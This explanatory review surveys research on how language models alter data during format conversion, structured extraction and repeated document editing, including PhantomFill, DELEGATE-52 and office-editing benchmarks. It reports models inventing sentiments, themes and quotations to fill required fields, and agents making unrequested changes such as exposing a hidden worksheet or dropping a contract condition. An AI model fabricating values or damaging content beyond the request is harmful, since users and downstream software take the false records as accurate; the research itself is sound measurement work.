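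In a longer test with 24 scripted conversations, 92.3% of the bypass's answers were entirely correct, compared with 45.7% when the model rewrote the data. With partial credit for matching fields, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%. The more relevant measure depends on the user. Someone looking for the cheapest flight may lose nothing if an expensive one is missing, but a program that counts available flights needs the complete list.

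The bypass copies values exactly, but it can still give a wrong answer if the model misunderstands the question. Wrong filter settings caused 22 of its 26 failures. In those cases, the user saw real flights that didn't match the request.

Hoang works for the company that runs the assistant and uses the bypass, and the answer key came from the same filtering software that the bypass relies on. Hand checks of the failed answers offer some protection against errors in that software. At first, the bypass did worse than the model on one category of questions. Hoang investigated and found three scoring mistakes, and after correction the bypass got all 25 of those questions right. The corrections may be sound, but a result in the company's favour might not have received the same scrutiny. The basic point doesn't depend on the scores, though, because copying a stored record should not change a departure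 time.

This approach works because the flight data was already structured. On a web page or in a PDF, a person or program must find the values before software can copy them.

### Markdown that breaks in the wrong place

Some conversions have every word right but still fail when a program reads them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, studied a common example involving code blocks in Markdown, which open and close with a line of three backticks called a fence. Suppose a model converts a software manual to Markdown and puts the whole result inside one code block so that the user can copy it. If the manual contains a code example with its own fences, the end of the example also closes the outer block, and the rest of the manual falls outside it. A longer outer fence, such as four backticks, prevents this, but models seldom use one.

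Lee and Kang tested nine models with prompts for short technical documents. Of the valid outputs in the main test, 38.0% had acceptable content but incorrect boundaries. The content check covered only headings, the programming language and the number of code blocks, so it wouldn't have detected a changed fact.

The 38.0% is also much higher than an ordinary user would see, because a third of the prompts required the model to wrap its whole answer in a code block, and 95.5% of those outputs had a boundary error. When Lee and Kang later gave 16 models 248 requests from public logs of real conversations, about 2% of the answers failed. The failure rate was 17.5% when the model chose to wrap its whole answer and 0.8% when it didn't.

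Newer models mostly avoid putting one fenced code block inside another, but they still often fail when they have to. When the prompt required an outer block, GPT-5.6 failed 97.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 99.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 34.7% of the time, but it rarely made the outer fence long enough when the inner one had four or five backticks.

These errors affect software that reads the model's output. Claude Opus 4.5 answered one user's request for a four-slide presentation with a file in a code block. The code fences clashed, so a program extracting the file would have recovered only about half the presentation. Comparing the answer with the request would not have revealed the problem, because the model had written all four slides.

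JSON doesn't have this weakness, because an opening brace looks different from a closing one. In a small comparison, all 16 models produced valid JSON every time, even with five or more levels of nesting. Deep nesting was also a poor predictor of invalid output in *ExtractBench*. The failures there involved much longer records, and the usual causes were stray commas and empty or incomplete answers.

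### The same content in a different file

Even a correct conversion can affect later results, because the next model may handle one format better than another. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, put the same information into plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (a table format with commas between values). They uploaded the files to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba and asked for decisions, such as the answer to a medical exam question or whether a bank customer was likely to default. They ran each of 1,000 cases three times in every format on every service, for a total of 48,000 runs.

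In 41.33% of comparisons, the decision was not the same in all four formats. In one example, a service correctly gave two patients equal priority when it read a text file, but when it read the same facts as CSV, it gave one higher priority based on details about their jobs.

That percentage includes some randomness, because a service could change its decision when given the same file again. For one set of medical records in CSV, OpenAI's service made the same decision all three times in only 14% of cases. The accuracy scores are better evidence that format matters. On those medical records, the four services averaged 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV, and in the worst case, changing the format lowered one service's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

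The experiment tested decisions, so it doesn't show how often a service would miscopy a value from each format. It also doesn't isolate the language model, because the services processed uploaded files in different ways and OpenAI's used a separate program to open them. Some of the errors may have arisen before the model read anything. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

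Zhang and colleagues also tried converting every file to the format that had worked best for each service and task. Decisions became much more consistent, but this was almost guaranteed, since each service now received the same format every time for a given task. The gain in accuracy is more informative. On the medical records, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 70% with CSV to 99% with Markdown.

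## Why does a model invent a value for a field that the source leaves empty?

The schema for the kettle page allowed `null` for the missing warranty, but a developer could have made `warranty_months` a required whole number. The model would then have no correct value to enter, and 12 is an obvious guess. Software that enforces the schema can force such a guess by blocking any answer that marks the value as missing. However, experiments suggest that models often invent a value even when they are able to mark it as missing.

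### How constrained decoding hides doubt

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this as

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

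Suppose a developer wants to know how people reacted to a social media post, but the model can't see any of the replies. The schema has three permitted labels. Treating each answer as a single token for simplicity, the probabilities might be:

| Answer | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.90 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Positive | 0.05 | 0.5 |

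The three labels had a combined probability of 0.10, so the software divides each label's probability by 0.10. If it then picks the most likely label, the record reads "positive". A model given hundreds of mostly favourable replies could produce the same record, so the output doesn't show that the first model had put 90% of its probability on not answering.

Companies that offer constrained decoding warn developers that a model may invent values to fill a schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says developers must mark every field as required, though they can imitate an optional field by allowing `null`. It warns that a model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema, because the model will still try to fill in the fields. Google Cloud's *Structured output* guide says that a model relies mainly on its training data when it must fill a field without enough information in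 the prompt.

Google Cloud's guide recommends allowing `null` to reduce hallucinations, and illustrates this with a weekly weather forecast. The wind field is required but may be `null`, and the sample output has `null` for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, when the text gives no wind speed. Humidity is optional, so the sample leaves it out on days when the text doesn't give it. The guide doesn't report how much allowing `null` reduces hallucinations.

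### PhantomFill: one question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent answers when the source contains none. The main test used forty social media posts, each with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. One post, for example, had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. Usman asked thirteen models how people were reacting, and changed only the format of the answer:

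- *Prose.* The model wrote two to four sentences and could explain that it had no replies to go on.
- *JSON with an escape value.* The model could enter `insufficient_evidence` or `null` in every field.
- *JSON with required fields.* The model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quotation. No field had an escape value.

A program scored the JSON answers, counting any concrete value as invented. A language model had to judge the prose answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. In a control version, each post came with three replies that agreed with each other, so a model that always answered that there was too little evidence would have scored badly.

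The table shows the share of answers that contained an invention. Each figure is based on 40 trials, except Opus's two JSON figures, which are based on 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
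| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers. It invented one every time when the fields were required, but never when it had an escape value, meaning an option to mark the information as missing. In one answer, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

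Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 very well, but it fits most of the other models much less well. Six of the open-weight models invented reactions in at least 92% of their prose answers, so required fields could hardly raise that rate. Haiku and Sonnet invented reactions less often with required fields than in prose.

### Models that broke the schema

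Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials, explaining why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program expecting JSON would fail on these answers, a problem that Usman calls the "refusal tax". For most uses, a visible failure is still better than a false record that nobody notices.

Haiku could refuse only because the schema was part of the prompt and no software enforced it. Constrained decoding would have prevented it from writing a prose explanation. Usman did not test what it would have written instead.

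GPT-5.5 was also free to refuse, so blocked tokens can't explain its 100%. Usman suggests that companies train models to treat following a requested format as a firm rule and admitting ignorance as a preference. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

Usman also ran five of the smaller open-weight models with constrained decoding. They invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials with required fields, and in every trial where the schema also permitted escape values. In the roughly 200 trials that permitted escape values, the models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction, but they used one 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was.

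Usman interprets this as the models refusing to go without an answer. A simpler explanation for the sentiment field is that thousands of likes make "positive" seem probable, though likes can't explain an invented quotation. The software did not force the models to invent either value, because an escape value was available. In terms of the worked example, the models must have given "no evidence" a low probability before any blocking.

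### Why fixed choices did worse than free text

In a second test, Usman gave the four commercial models 20 customer support tickets. Each had details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words there was only a note that the call had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with escape values, and invented something in every record with required fields. Its results for the individual fields were very different:

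| Required field | Type | Records with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Fixed choice | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" in the quotation field because that field accepted free text. The sentiment field accepted only moods from a fixed list, so the model chose one such as "frustrated", apparently inferring it from the high priority and the three earlier contacts.

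The type of field may not be the whole explanation, since inventing a customer's quotation is also a more obvious fabrication than guessing a mood. The small open-weight models in the earlier test readily invented quotations even though the field accepted free text. A free-text field also has a practical drawback, because a program that displays customer quotations would show "no quote available" as if a customer had said it.

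The Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. Sonnet, which had made up a crowd's reaction in 90% of the earlier trials, refused to fill in the required fields for all 20 tickets, so a model's record on one kind of document is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Opus returned its own JSON object with a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. This broke the schema, but a program could still read it. When the tickets included transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly.

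### Telling the model not to infer

Usman also tried an instruction that forbade models to infer sentiment and told them to state when reaction data was missing. The instruction cut inventions from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose on an earlier version of the task. When the output format had required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4 went from inventing every time to filling the whole record with `null`, which constrained decoding would have blocked. Opus avoided inventing with or without the instruction.

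Each model had only ten trials, so inventing a value in all ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The instruction could have helped somewhat without the test detecting it.

A similar instruction worked much better in a different setting. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested three models on 40 goals in genetic engineering, each requiring six figures that only specialised software could calculate. Without that software, the models made up 97.1% to 100% of the 240 figures. When told not to fabricate, two models made up none and the third, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, made up five.

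Ali and colleagues compared prompts, not output formats, so their result doesn't contradict Usman's. Their models also had no source document, which makes the experiment partly a test of memory. Still, the result shows that an instruction can prevent most inventions. Ali and colleagues stress that even zero out of 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%, and that an instruction that works on one model may fail on another. Their paper presents a software layer meant to replace reliance on such instructions.

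### How far the PhantomFill results apply

PhantomFill is the work of one researcher, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Its inputs contain nothing that would answer the question, whereas in ordinary extraction, as with the kettle, most fields have a value and one or two don't. The 100% figures therefore don't estimate how often a model would invent a warranty. The posts also came from templates, so 40 similar trials may be weaker evidence than 40 varied ones. The sentiment field may even have been answerable, since a like is a mild sign of approval.

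The abstract overstates the findings in two places. It states that none of the nine open-weight models used the escape value, but Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials. It also states that GPT-5.5 invented customer quotations, but the results for the individual fields show none in the 20 tickets.

The test left out Google's commercial models, and newer models have since replaced those it included. In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested a partly different set, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They took product information from shopping livestreams, removed some of it or introduced contradictions, and asked 3,182 questions. The models answered in JSON, which had a field for declining to answer and let them leave the factual value empty.

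The model that was best at choosing the right response from four candidates did so 86.83% of the time, but it correctly described the state of the evidence in only 38.50% of cases. Much of that gap may be harmless, because in 54% of the questions some sources were missing but the rest were enough to answer, and a model lost the point if it described this evidence as complete. The 38.50% therefore doesn't measure how often the model invented an answer, but it does suggest that a model can misjudge whether evidence is missing even when it uses a form with an escape option.

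### The debate over format and reasoning

Researchers had already been debating whether required formats make models reason less well. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks, comparing free prose with increasingly strict formats. Reasoning generally got worse as the format became stricter. On a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 did much worse in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. All its JSON answers put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the model answered before doing any working.

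JSON mode often matched or beat prose on classification, and Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes. A fixed list helps when it includes the right answer, but the list in PhantomFill did not.

Developers can easily get the order of fields wrong. OpenAI's service follows the order in the schema. Google Cloud's service, outside its Python toolkit, defaults to alphabetical order with required fields first. If both fields were required, `answer` would again come before `reason`. Developers can set the order explicitly.

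Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells tools for structured generation, disputes the findings in *Say What You Mean*. He points out that Tam and colleagues used different prompts for prose and JSON, and that one JSON prompt mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with structured generation than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). Kurt's criticism of the prompts is more convincing than these scores, which are weak evidence that structure helps. The largest gap, four points, amounts to about six answers on a 150-question test.

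Lee and colleagues later separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. For six open-weight models, asking caused an average loss of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format through constrained decoding caused a loss of 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when only asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did very badly when software enforced a format other than JSON. It sometimes filled the answer field with a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution.

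Studies still disagree about the size of the effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and another that found strict enforcement lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are most at risk, because producing valid JSON takes up more of their limited capacity.

One remedy is to let the model answer freely and convert the answer afterwards. This improved accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and clearly worsened it in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that takes a single pass, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token and constrained decoding begins. Neither method solves the problem of an empty field by itself. GPT-5.5 could explain in the first pass that it had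 seen no replies, but if the form lacked an escape value, the second pass would have nowhere to record that.

Most of these experiments used questions that had answers, so they measured mistakes in reasoning rather than invented values. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to conversion, extracting data from images into JSON. All six models they compared got fewer fields right through the providers' structured output services than with the schema in an ordinary prompt, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. However, the prompt also included rules for missing values, which the reference answers followed, and this may explain part of the gap.

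### Placeholders and escape values

Feng and colleagues' rules are another way to deal with a required field that has no value in the source. The model first uses any default value that the schema provides. Otherwise, it enters a fixed placeholder that depends on the type of field. On the kettle page, the results could look like this:

| Type of field | Placeholder | Example | How a reader might take it |
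|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `#` | `"colour": "#"` | Clearly a placeholder |
| Number | `0` | `"warranty_months": 0` | The kettle has no warranty |
| True or false | `false` | `"auto_shut_off": false` | The kettle doesn't switch itself off |
| Date | `1970-01-01` | `"release_date": "1970-01-01"` | Probably a placeholder |
| Fixed choice | First value on the list | `"energy_rating": "A"` | The kettle is highly efficient |

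Fixed rules suit a benchmark because they give each missing value one correct answer that a program can check. They also stop the model from choosing the most plausible guess. But a shop that imported these records would publish false statements about the kettle. The placeholder can also change with the schema's limits. If the schema set a minimum warranty of one month, the rules would produce a one-month warranty.

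An escape value, such as `null` for a number or date or "not stated" in a fixed list, avoids this confusion. In PhantomFill, adding one reduced GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers from 100% to zero, but eight of the nine open-weight models still invented answers at least 92% of the time. A developer using a small model would therefore need to test it on documents with known gaps, and on complete ones in case it writes "not stated" where the source gives a value.

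## What happens to a document that a model converts or edits many times?

If a model writes £49.00 instead of £39.00 when it converts the kettle page to JSON, the next conversion starts from the wrong price. A second model that turns the JSON into Markdown will copy £49.00 faithfully, and anyone who checks only that step will find nothing wrong. The same can happen when people ask an AI agent to make a series of edits to one file and don't read every version. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft Research published in April 2026, tests how much of a document survives such a series. After 20 steps, the best model had preserved about 81% of the content on average.

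### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To check an edited document, a researcher normally needs a correct version to compare it with, and preparing thousands of those by hand would take a long time. The Microsoft researchers instead chose edits that have an exact inverse. Take this small invented ledger:

| No. | Payee | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hill Stationers | Office | £42.10 |
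| 2 | Northern Rail | Travel | £86.00 |
| 3 | Hill Stationers | Office | £17.50 |
| 4 | Station Taxis | Travel | £12.40 |

In the forward step, the model splits the ledger into one file per category and records each entry's original position. In the backward step, it merges the files into a single ledger in the original order. A program then parses the first and last ledgers into entries and compares them. Extra spaces don't affect the score, but it falls if the amount of the second stationery bill changes to £71.50.

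This is a round trip, which the researchers write as

$$t = M(s; x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t; x^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s})$$

where $s$ is the original document, $M$ is the model, $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ are the forward and backward instructions, $t$ is the edited version and $\hat{s}$ is the reconstruction. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1. The next round trip starts from $\hat{s}$, but the program still compares the result with the original $s$, so errors accumulate. Every step takes place in a new session, and the model that merges the files has never seen the ledger they came from.

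The comparison depends on the parser, and the researchers wrote a separate one for each kind of document. They tested each parser by deleting parts of a document and confirming that the score fell by at least the share removed. General-purpose measures were a poor substitute. GPT-5.4's ratings of how well the original and the reconstruction matched had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers' scores when the two documents had similar lengths.

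### How much the models preserved

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, chess games, music notation and Python code. It has 310 "work environments", each built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each environment has several reversible edits (2,125 across all environments) and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need. Nineteen models each carried out ten round trips, or 20 interactions, per environment.

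The table shows the average share of content preserved at the end for seven of the models. The last two columns cover "critical failures", which the researchers define as a loss of at least 10 percentage points in a single round trip.

| Model | Content preserved | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 50% | 86% |
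| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 61% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 96% | 96% |

The first three models lost 25% on average, the figure that most coverage of the research repeated, but the losses were concentrated in some runs, so the average doesn't describe a typical document. Most of Gemini's runs had no critical failure. GPT-5.4 had critical failures in 55% of its runs, and these accounted for an average loss of 26.4 points across all runs, or about 48 points in each affected run. Someone who tried GPT-5.4 on two or three files might therefore see almost no damage and conclude that it was safe for the rest.

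OpenAI's models also improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later in March 2026, preserved 71.5%. Newer models have since replaced all the leading models in the table and may lose much less on this test.

### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content in its first round trip and had 71.5% left after ten. If it had kept 94.3% of what remained each time, it would have ended with about 56% ($0.943^{10}$).

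| Round trips | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss | 94.3% | 88.9% | 79.1% | 70.3% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Observed | 94.3% | 89.3% | 82.0% | 76.4% | 73.1% | 71.5% |

One reason is probably that the average combines easy documents with hard ones. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% in every round trip, the average would again be 94.3% after one round trip but about 65% after ten, because the easy half never gets worse.

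The slowdown may also be partly a product of the test, because an environment has about seven edits on average and later round trips mostly repeat earlier ones. In a separate experiment, models performed the same edit and its inverse ten times. GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% this way, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the edits varied. Splitting a ledger by category may damage it the first time but cause little further damage when repeated, whereas a different kind of edit can introduce new kinds of errors. People who work on a document over several weeks are more likely to ask for different edits than to repeat one.

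The loss continued, however, when the researchers extended the series to 50 round trips by repeating the same edits, and GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7%. A constant loss would have left about 5%.

### Deleted entries and altered ones

A missing entry is easier to notice than an altered one, because the document gets shorter. To separate the two, the researchers counted elements such as ledger entries before and after a round trip. If $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the original, $n_{\text{gen}}$ the number in the reconstruction and $s$ now stands for the similarity score, then

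$$\text{coverage} = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{corruption} = \text{coverage} - s$$

If a model returns only 90 entries from a 100-entry ledger and the result scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 10 points of the 30-point loss and corruption for the other 20.

Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models did less damage, but a larger share of it was corruption, which a quick look would miss. The method overstates corruption somewhat, because if a model drops ten entries and invents ten others, the count stays the same and the whole loss is classed as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures by type in a second analysis, they found a smaller difference between models,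 with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

The researchers took five documents of about 10,000 tokens, including a ledger and a calendar, and made shorter versions by removing entries. GPT-5.4 then performed the same edits on each version.

| Document size | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
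| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Each entry seems to have been at greater risk in a longer document. Having more chances to make at least one mistake, as the models in Hoang's study did with long flight tables, can't explain this result, because the score here is a share of the content. If every entry ran the same risk regardless of the document's length, long and short ledgers would lose the same percentage. The gap between the shortest and longest documents widened from 7 points to more than 31. The researchers describe this as snowballing, though ordinary compounding would produce an even wider gap. The experiment used only one model and five documents at each size.

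Irrelevant files did little harm at first but more over time. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten. For GPT-4.1, removing them slightly lowered the early scores but raised the final score by 2.8 points.

The kind of document also mattered. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up post by the Microsoft researchers, reports that Python files lost less than 1% on average. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 preserved 97.3% of science and engineering files but 89.9% of everyday documents such as calendars. Repetitive files tended to do better and ordinary prose worse. Some of these differences may reflect the scoring, since each kind of document has its own parser and some may be stricter than others.

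Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were slightly harder than local changes to the text, but this difference explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. The number of operations in an edit made a more visible difference. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on edits with one operation and 82.6% on edits that combined five operations, such as sorting, classifying and calculating.

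### Why tools did not help

In the main test, the model had to write out the whole document after every edit, including the parts it wasn't supposed to change. An agent with tools can avoid this. For example, it can run a short program that sorts a ledger without retyping any amounts. The researchers gave four models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python, and all four did worse than they had without the tools.

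| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The researchers point to the overhead of working with tools to explain why the models did worse with them. The models took in 2.0 to 4.6 times as many input tokens, and longer inputs seem to make errors more likely. They did worse even though the tools let them leave irrelevant files unopened, which they mostly did.

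Software developer Simon Willison (simonw) questioned the result in a Hacker News discussion titled *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that reading a file and then writing it out again is still a round trip through the model, with an extra step. The editing tools in modern coding agents can replace a short piece of text without changing the rest of the file. His objection applies less to GPT-5.4, which made roughly half its edits by running code and half by writing out files. But the researchers described their setup as basic, and Microsoft cautions against treating it as representative of commercial systems.

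Later evidence suggests that the choice of tools greatly affects how well a model handles documents. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, text documents, slides and PDFs, and varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.5 completed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document commands, 52.4% with a command line, and 64.8% with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. This spread is larger than the differences between most of the models they tested. The rates are for single tasks, so they don't show how much a document would lose over 20 edits, but they make it risky to generalise from results with one basic harness.

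### Objections to the round trip

A round-trip score covers two edits, so a low score doesn't show which edit went wrong. If the model splits the ledger correctly but makes a mistake when merging it, the score falls, even though a user who wanted only the split would have had no problem. If errors were equally likely in both directions, GPT-5.4's loss of 5.7% in the first round trip would be about 2.9% per edit.

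Errors can also cancel out. If the model puts the taxi fare in the Office file by mistake, the split is wrong, but merging the files restores the original ledger and the round trip gets a perfect score. A model could also score perfectly by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 individual steps. By its classification, the model attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of steps, and only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is usually easier to reverse than a complete one, so these cases may inflate the scores.

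Ambiguous instructions would have the opposite effect. If the instruction to merge the ledger doesn't make clear whether to keep the old entry numbers, a model could lose marks for a reasonable choice. The researchers ran every edit and its inverse five times with each of two models, then examined the edits on which both models scored below 80%. They rewrote or deleted those with faulty instructions. This check could have missed an ambiguity that lowered a score by only 10 or 15 points. The researchers had also shortened the instructions to make them more realistic, which may have removed details that some models needed.

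Few people would split a ledger and merge it again ten times. The test also requires edits that can be reversed exactly, which excludes many common requests, such as shortening a report or improving its style. Microsoft calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and emphasises that it doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. In other respects, the test was easier than real work. The documents were short, and each instruction described the edit fully, whereas users often give vague requests and correct them later. The percentages are therefore much more useful for comparing models and conditions than for predicting how much of a particular report will survive a month of editing.

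The software engineer Julien Danjou, in *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation*, argues that people should respond by running automatic checks after each step, as programmers already do with human work. This would suit the pattern of rare but large failures. A count of ledger entries, for example, could reveal that a tenth of them had vanished, though not that £17.50 had become £71.50.

### Editing spreadsheets, slides and documents

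Researchers can avoid the inverse edit by specifying in advance what the edited file should contain. This takes more preparation, but it tests the kind of request that office workers make. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks in which an agent must make every required change and no others.

In one task, an analyst wants California's electricity total for January 2024 corrected from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The corrected figure must appear in the workbook, in a chart in the slides and in the conclusions, while the raw records and the figures for other states and months must stay the same. An agent can make too few changes, such as correcting only the workbook, or too many, such as also rewriting the raw records.

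Wu and Wu tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, with results up to late September 2026. The Codex results are labelled as coming from a GPT-6 model. An answer passed only if it satisfied every check for the task.

| Level | Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one small change in one file | 50 | 86% | 58% | 84% |
| Medium: changes that affect related content | 70 | 53% | 50% | 63% |
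| Hard: a workbook, slides and a document together | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the hard tasks, the products delivered complete sets of files that opened properly in 46, 50 and 49 cases out of 50, but none of these sets passed. Unrequested damage was one reason, and every answer also lacked at least one required change. The average score for the required changes was between 35 and 44 out of 100.

The damage is easier to isolate in the easy tasks, where Codex made the requested change in all 50 but still failed eight. In all eight, which were spreadsheets, a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible. This could be a nuisance if the sheet holds the options for a drop-down menu, and more serious if someone hid it because it was confidential. On the medium tasks, Codex made every required change in 49 cases but failed five of them, and WorkBuddy made every required change in 45 but failed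 eight of them.

Some of WorkBuddy's other failures would be hard to see in the finished file:

- In a workbook with correct current values, the agent was reported to have replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with a fixed number. The figure would be right today but would no longer update when the data changed.
- After a change to the rule for late flights, a delay of 15 minutes counted as late. The summary and timeline still described a flight with exactly that delay as on time.
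- A payment deadline changed to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but the agent dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

In the last case, the agent dropped a condition from a sentence it had to edit, which makes the omission easy to overlook. A reader checking for the new deadline would find it and might not remember the condition.

The 0% on hard tasks doesn't mean the files were useless, because one failed check out of many is enough to fail a task. Some checks compare exact text or internal labels, so they may reject acceptable alternatives. On the hard tasks, text outside the requested change failed its check in all 49 sets that Codex delivered, but that count doesn't distinguish a changed comma from a deleted paragraph. No independent reviewers have judged the files. The 50 hard tasks also share four basic scenarios, so a single recurring difficulty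 could affect many of them. Testing conditions weren't the same for all three products, so small differences between their results are unreliable.

*DocOps* provides a better-tested set of automatic checks. Like Wu and Wu, Jiang and colleagues inspect the file itself instead of asking a language model to judge it. Their programs check that the requested content is present, that formulas work and the structure is intact, and that the agent hasn't damaged parts it should have left alone, such as other worksheets. A human reviewer examined 128 of the verdicts and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were wrong passes and three were wrong failures. The programs also caught 174 of 180 errors that the researchers deliberately introduced into correct files.

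The best of the twelve models, GPT-5.5, completed 67.1% of the tasks when it used Codex with added written guidance on handling each file type. Performance fell sharply on tasks with long workflows or several documents. The models did better on PDF tasks than on Excel tasks, which were especially difficult because changing one cell can affect formulas elsewhere. Success rates for the most complex Excel workflows were close to zero.

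Jiang and colleagues identify destructive editing as one of three main causes of failure, along with losing track of the document's overall state and accepting results that only look right. Agents turned structured objects into plain text, or broke formulas and tables beyond repair. Other failed tasks may have left the document unfinished but undamaged. The source files were synthetic and compact, with clearly defined limits on what the agent could change, so an old company workbook full of undocumented formulas could be harder to edit.

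Both office benchmarks test a single request, so they don't show how damage builds up over several. *AVCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that edit audio and video projects, tests this on a small scale with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. On 50 tasks, the agents received three editing goals one after another in the same session. More than 92% of the edits that had passed their checks remained correct in later rounds. The agents also had to preserve the original material, and between 88% and 92% of the preservation checks they passed initially still held by the third round. They thus protected their own edits slightly better than the material they started with. Video projects are very different from ledgers, and some of the difficulty lay in reproducing the source at all, because preservation scores were already low when the agents only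 had to reconstruct it.

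## Why do models depart from a source they can read?

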